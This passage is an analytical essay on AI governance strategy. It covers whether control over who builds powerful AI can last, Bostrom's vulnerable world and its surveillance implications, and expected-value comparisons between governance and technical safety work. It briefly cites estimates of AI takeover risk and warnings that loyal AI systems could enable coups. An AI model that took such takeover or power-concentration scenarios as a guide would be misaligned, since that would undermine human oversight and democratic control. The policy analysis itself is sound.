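The person they were debating agreed that some concentration of power was probably necessary, but was unsure how much. This person suggested spreading power while building resilience, perhaps through "defensive enclaves", such as a town with filtered air, secure computers and its own stockpiles. They thought this could work if everyone's AI were about equally good, but probably not if one side had a much better model.

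Enclaves could prevent an attack from killing everyone, which is worth a lot. They would do much less for the people outside them.

The case for restriction depends on advanced AI revealing at least one cheap weapon for which there is no adequate defence. Nobody has established that it will, though it is quite plausible given how many weapons might be possible. Even then, restricting models might not stop people from getting the weapon. As training gets cheaper, the enforcers would have to watch more and more people. The LessWrong commenter accepts this, and says that the enforcers must either keep expanding their surveillance or use an early lead to stop everyone else for good. If the commenter is right that algorithms can't be contained, even a powerful enforcer would have only a few years before it faced that choice.

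### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Many cities would have been destroyed. Banning the research wouldn't have worked for long, because students would have discovered the secret themselves, and a government couldn't have removed all the glass and metal from the economy.

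His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

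Conditions are dangerous when states can't reliably stop small groups before they act, countries can't reliably cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. The threat of punishment doesn't stop them, and they may make up more than one in a million people.

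He also doubts that reducing their number would help much. Halving it might lower the risk from an easy weapon of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know within several orders of magnitude how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Half as many would often still be more than enough, and in other cases even the full number would be too few.

The same reasoning applies to defences. In the earlier example, halving the success rate cut the yearly risk from 39% to 22% because we knew the numbers. Suppose instead that the expected number of successful attacks per year could be anything from a thousandth to a thousand, with each power of ten equally likely. The average yearly risk is about 54%, and halving the success rate lowers it only to about 49%. A modest improvement therefore helps much less against an unknown weapon than against a threat we understand, and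 we may need defences that are hundreds of times better.

Bostrom thinks only extremely effective preventive policing could protect the world against this kind of weapon in general. That requires much more than Weber's monopoly on violence, which a state can have even though murders happen. Arresting a murderer afterwards isn't enough if he has destroyed a city. So the LessWrong commenter asked for too little if the worry is a weapon like this, because a government could overpower every group in the country and still fail to find the one with the weapon in time.

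In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns of the dangers of relying too much on governance.

### What the enforcer could do to everyone else

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone has to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to suspicious behavior, and the officer can send a drone or the police. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. He isn't recommending it, and says he has left aside almost all the arguments against it.

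Those arguments are very strong. A government that can stop anyone from secretly preparing an attack can also keep an opposition party from organizing in secret. A system that can catch the one dangerous person in a million can easily find a journalist's source.

The officials who run the system could also take power for themselves. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar of Forethought warned that a small group with enough loyal AI systems could launch a coup without the cooperation of thousands of people. She also thinks democracy could lose its meaning without a coup, if elections continued but a few people controlled the AI that helps select the candidates and shapes what voters know.

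People could find it hard to regain their influence. Today, workers can strike, and governments depend on taxes from their wages. If AI did nearly all the work, Hadshar says, governments could get their revenue from the AI industry and might stop caring what citizens wanted, as some oil-rich dictatorships have. This isn't inevitable, since Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still had human police, soldiers and civil servants who could refuse orders.

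The commenter who wants to restrict powerful AI thinks even rule by a few might be bearable, because AI could make goods so cheap that a ruler with only a little kindness would give everyone a very comfortable life. An uncontrolled superweapon, by contrast, might kill everyone. Rule by a few may well be better than extinction, but people's comfort would depend on the ruler's goodwill, and they would have no way to remove the ruler if that goodwill ended.

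The risk therefore depends heavily on how long the arrangement lasts. If an enforcer has a 1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance is about 2% over two years and about 40% over fifty. An emergency restriction that gives hospitals time to repair their computers is much less dangerous than a permanent one, if somebody can make the enforcer lift it.

### Barak against a monopoly on intelligence

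Barak (2026), a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, writes in *All Watched Over* that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", whether it is the government, a safety-conscious company or a well-behaved AI. He thinks the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances. He doubts that a period of central control would lead to a decentralised future, because revolutions often end in authoritarian rule.

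Barak accepts that the risks are real, but points out that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away people's freedom. There were many Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed its mass surveillance. In hindsight, he thinks the lost freedom wasn't worth it. He considers perfect safety impossible, but wants people to invest in safeguards while testing how large the risks are and how well the safeguards work.

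His history is a good reason to demand evidence before giving a government extraordinary powers. But no Soviet spy or terrorist of those years could have killed a large part of humanity alone. Tests can also come too late if a weapon causes a disaster the first time it is used. If such a weapon were possible, Barak's checks and balances would restrain the government without stopping the attacker.

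Those who want an enforcer with a monopoly on AI also ask for more than ordinary policing requires. A government with a thousand times as many chips as a militia can defeat the militia without a monopoly. The case for a monopoly is strongest when a single successful attack would be catastrophic, because even a government with a thousandfold advantage would fail to stop a few attacks.

Hadshar suggests ways to keep the number of dangerous groups small without giving one group all the power. She would make sure that legislators, courts and investigative journalists have access to the best AI, so that it isn't limited to the executive. She is also wary of putting all development into one international project, and prefers a body modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. This body would buy AI from several competing developers,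 who could then check one another's systems, although the arrangement would last only until outsiders could build equally dangerous models themselves.

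## What to work on if governance may fail

People who want to make AI less dangerous can try to restrict who builds it, study how to make it safe, or prepare hospitals and laboratories for its misuse. The second LessWrong commenter first advised people to "mostly ignore" worlds where algorithms dominate AI progress and nations can't control who trains a superintelligence. The commenter meant to ignore them only when making decisions, and still counted them when predicting what will happen.

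### Planning for the less likely world

It can be sensible to act on something you think is probably false. Suppose a patient has either a virus that no drug can treat (80% likely) or a bacterial infection that an antibiotic would cure (20%). The doctor should still prescribe the antibiotic, even though a virus is more likely. The drug can make a difference only if the infection is bacterial, so the doctor can ignore the virus when deciding whether to give it.

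But if oxygen would help a patient with the virus, a doctor who ignores the virus altogether won't give it. The antibiotic also mustn't make the virus worse. And the doctor still needs the 80% estimate for other decisions, such as whether to isolate the patient.

The commenter's advice has the first of these problems. If governance is useless in an uncontrollable world, people shouldn't do governance work for the sake of that world. But ignoring that world altogether makes sense only if every other kind of work is useless there too. The commenter evidently didn't believe this, because in a later comment they recommended technical safety research and less risky biotechnology for that world.

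The first commenter objected, "I don't want to just give up in 80% of cases!" A scenario's high probability isn't by itself a reason to work on it, as the untreatable virus shows, but it does make any work that helps in that scenario more valuable. At those odds, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in uncontrollable worlds does four times as much good as the same reduction in controllable worlds.

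The two commenters disagree less than it seems. The second largely accepted the objection, and both then named work that would help if nobody controls who builds powerful AI. The first commenter's later idea, mutual-inspection contracts, is itself a form of governance. They still disagree about how much good any rules can do in such a world.

### Useless or only weak

A simple formula makes the dispute clearer:

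value of a kind of work = Σ P(world) × (reduction in risk that the work achieves in that world).

The sum includes every world one thinks possible. A fair comparison of two kinds of work uses the same amount of effort for each, such as one more year from a team of ten. That should be the *next* year of work, because the first people in a field usually take the easiest problems.

All the numbers in this table are invented. They give the reduction in risk in percentage points.

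| Kind of work | If building is controllable (20%) | If it isn't (80%) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Governance that is useless in the uncontrollable world | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Governance that is weak there | 5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Governance that does harm there | 5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |

If governance work achieves nothing in the uncontrollable world, it is worth as much as technical work, and the team has no reason to prefer either. If it achieves even half a point there, it is worth 40% more than technical work. The team should then choose governance as long as the chance of a controllable world is above about 11%. That threshold is 20% if governance achieves nothing in the uncontrollable world.

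Half a point is a modest requirement. Rules that bind only willing developers still make those developers more careful, and pressure on cloud hosts and payment firms stops some of the others. But nobody has measured any of these quantities. Someone who thinks governance would cut the risk by only one point in the controllable world should prefer technical work to all three kinds of governance in the table.

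The last row shows how ignoring the more likely world can do harm. A law that lets only a few licensed companies use the strongest models might work very well if the government can enforce it. If criminals get such models anyway, the law mainly stops hospitals from using them to find flaws in their own software. Anyone who ignores uncontrollable worlds counts only the five points the law earns when it can be enforced, and so supports it.

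### When the work changes the odds

The table takes the 20% as fixed, but governance may change which world arrives. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if building is controllable and 30% if it isn't. The overall risk is then

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 30% = 26%.

Now suppose governance work cuts the first risk to 5%, does nothing about the second, and makes a controllable world two points more likely. The overall risk becomes

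0.22 × 5% + 0.78 × 30% = 24.5%.

The work is worth 1.5 points instead of 1, even though it is useless if no one can control who builds powerful AI. Two points may be realistic, since how fast powerful AI spreads depends partly on whether a few companies publish their model weights and how well others guard their secrets.

This is also a reason to be careful with pessimistic assumptions. Hobbhahn's plan in *What's the short timeline plan?* assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing. The reader who wanted a rival plan built around governments replied that Hobbhahn's plan leaves out work that might get the American government involved, or make its involvement useful. The reader added that governments sometimes change course suddenly, citing the Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

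Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much political will matters. He is an AI safety researcher, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if countries cooperate closely and take about ten years over safety, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. If those figures are right, making the best case two points more likely at the expense of the worst is worth

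0.02 × (75 − 7) ≈ 1.4 points.

Greenblatt nevertheless recommends working mainly on two intermediate cases. In one, a leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on safety. In the other, a small team has to work with a limited share of its company's computers. His recommendation therefore puts most of the effort into worlds where governments do little. But his plans depend on the most careful developers also being the most advanced. If everyone could build equally powerful AI, a company's lead would do very little for safety.

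### When one kind of work depends on another

Adding up the separate values of technical work and governance also assumes that neither affects the other. A safety technique prevents accidents only at developers that use it. Suppose it would cut the risk by two points if every developer used it, but only half do so voluntarily. If the benefit is proportional to use, the technique cuts the risk by one point. A law that raises use to 90% increases that reduction to 1.8 points, and the extra 0.8 requires both the technique and the law.

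Hobbhahn's post describes how safety work similarly depends on security. If somebody steals a model, most work on making it safe becomes much less useful, because nobody can guarantee that the thief will apply it.

If almost anyone can train a superintelligence, careless people can too, and they may not use the best safety methods. Estimates that give technical safety "one point in both worlds" therefore seem generous, and the second commenter's advice to turn to technical work is weaker than it first appears. By contrast, defences such as screening DNA orders work regardless of who built the attacker's AI or how.

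Research may be worth starting even if there isn't time to finish it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete alignment research agenda can be useful if future AI systems take it up, because without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. The same argument could apply to mutual-inspection contracts. People might never finish designing them before powerful AI spreads, but a half-finished design would give an AI something specific to complete.

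### Betting on a world that can be saved

The formula counts percentage points, and the same effort may change the risk by very different amounts depending on how high it already is. Doubling the odds of survival raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to about 2%. Concentrating on controllable worlds therefore makes most sense if the uncontrollable ones are nearly hopeless, and the second commenter didn't think they were.

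*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* responds to Yudkowsky, who had argued that humanity is very likely doomed and should still do what it can to improve its odds. It discusses how to act if the odds really are that bad. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a draw that could still save a losing player. A good player in that position assumes the card will come and plays accordingly, because nothing else can win.

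If several things all have to go right for people to survive, it is reasonable to work on one of them even when the others look unlikely. For example, a governance researcher can work on chip inspections without being confident that the United States and China will ever sign an agreement. The essay distinguishes this from assuming something merely because it is comforting, so the researcher shouldn't start believing that the two countries will sign.

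Making several such assumptions also quickly narrows the range of futures a plan fits. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recalls Yudkowsky saying that a person gets to make such an assumption about once. If someone assumes that building is controllable (20%), that the great powers will cooperate (say 20%) and that inspections will work (say 50%), and the three are independent, the plan fits only 2% of possible futures.

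Other readers doubted the comparison with cards because nobody can list the ways AI could turn out well, as a Magic player can list the cards left in the deck. A person who bets everything on one of those ways may therefore ruin others without noticing. One reader worried that a hundred people each playing to their own outs would often undermine one another. For example, one group might publish strong models to help defenders while another tries to keep those models secret.

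Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to uncertainty about whether AI research will be fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future without a takeover. Forethought estimates that this future would be 30–50% better in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very early transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. So if the two cases are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should favour the 2027 case only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

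The best choice also depends on who is choosing. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may do the most good by preparing for the early case. Donors may do more good in the later one, because new organisations need time to put large sums to use. Forethought calls its note rough and isn't very confident in the numbers.

The value of governance work also depends on how good the future would be if it succeeded. If the only way to control who builds powerful AI is a permanent surveillance state, preventing a catastrophe there is worth less than preventing one in a free country. Work on limiting the enforcer's power would then make the rest of governance more valuable.

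### What to measure

The thread doesn't propose any of the empirical measures that the first commenter wanted, but the earlier evidence suggests several.

| What to measure | Reading that suggests control will fail | Reading that suggests control can last | Measured today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing model | Tenfold or more | Threefold or less | Yes, but estimates differ widely |
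| How much new methods help small training runs | As much as large ones | Much less | Barely, and only with small models |
| Lag of open-weight models behind the frontier | Short and shrinking | Long or growing | Yes, regularly |
| Largest decentralised training run as a share of the largest frontier run | Rising | Flat or falling | From time to time |
| Share of advanced chips whose owner and location governments know | Falling | Close to all | Only rough estimates |
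| Time before a lab's secret method reaches its competitors | Weeks | Years | Not publicly |
| Contests between teams with the same AI and very different numbers of chips | The small team often holds out | The large team nearly always wins | Hardly at all |

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is the easiest of these measures to track, but also the easiest to misread, because it depends heavily on whether a few companies keep publishing their models. The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability is a better guide to how long chip controls can last.

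The contests would most directly test the claim about states within a state. Researchers could give two teams the same open-weight model, give one team a hundred times as many chips, and have it defend a simulated power grid against the other. They could then repeat the test with only ten times as many. If the extra chips made little difference, the government's larger supply of chips would be much less reassuring.

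Even an imperfect measurement could change what people should work on. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that building is controllable, then gets a result that is three times as likely if it is controllable as if it isn't. The odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, so the chance rises to 43%. In the invented example, governance work that helps only if building is controllable would then be worth 2.1 points, twice as much as technical work. If the result were instead three times as likely when building is uncontrollable, the chance would fall to 8% and governance work would be worth only 0.4 points.

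It would help if people wrote down beforehand which results would change their minds. After years of work on compute governance, a researcher has a reason to read an ambiguous result as good news for chip controls, while one who has spent that time on technical safety has a reason to read it as bad news.

The indicators may also support different conclusions about different dangers. A government could keep control of the frontier for ten years but, within three, lose control of models that can help design a pathogen. Someone worried mainly about pathogens would then have good reason to work on defences now, while someone worried about one company overpowering the state could still do a lot of good by working on rules for that company.
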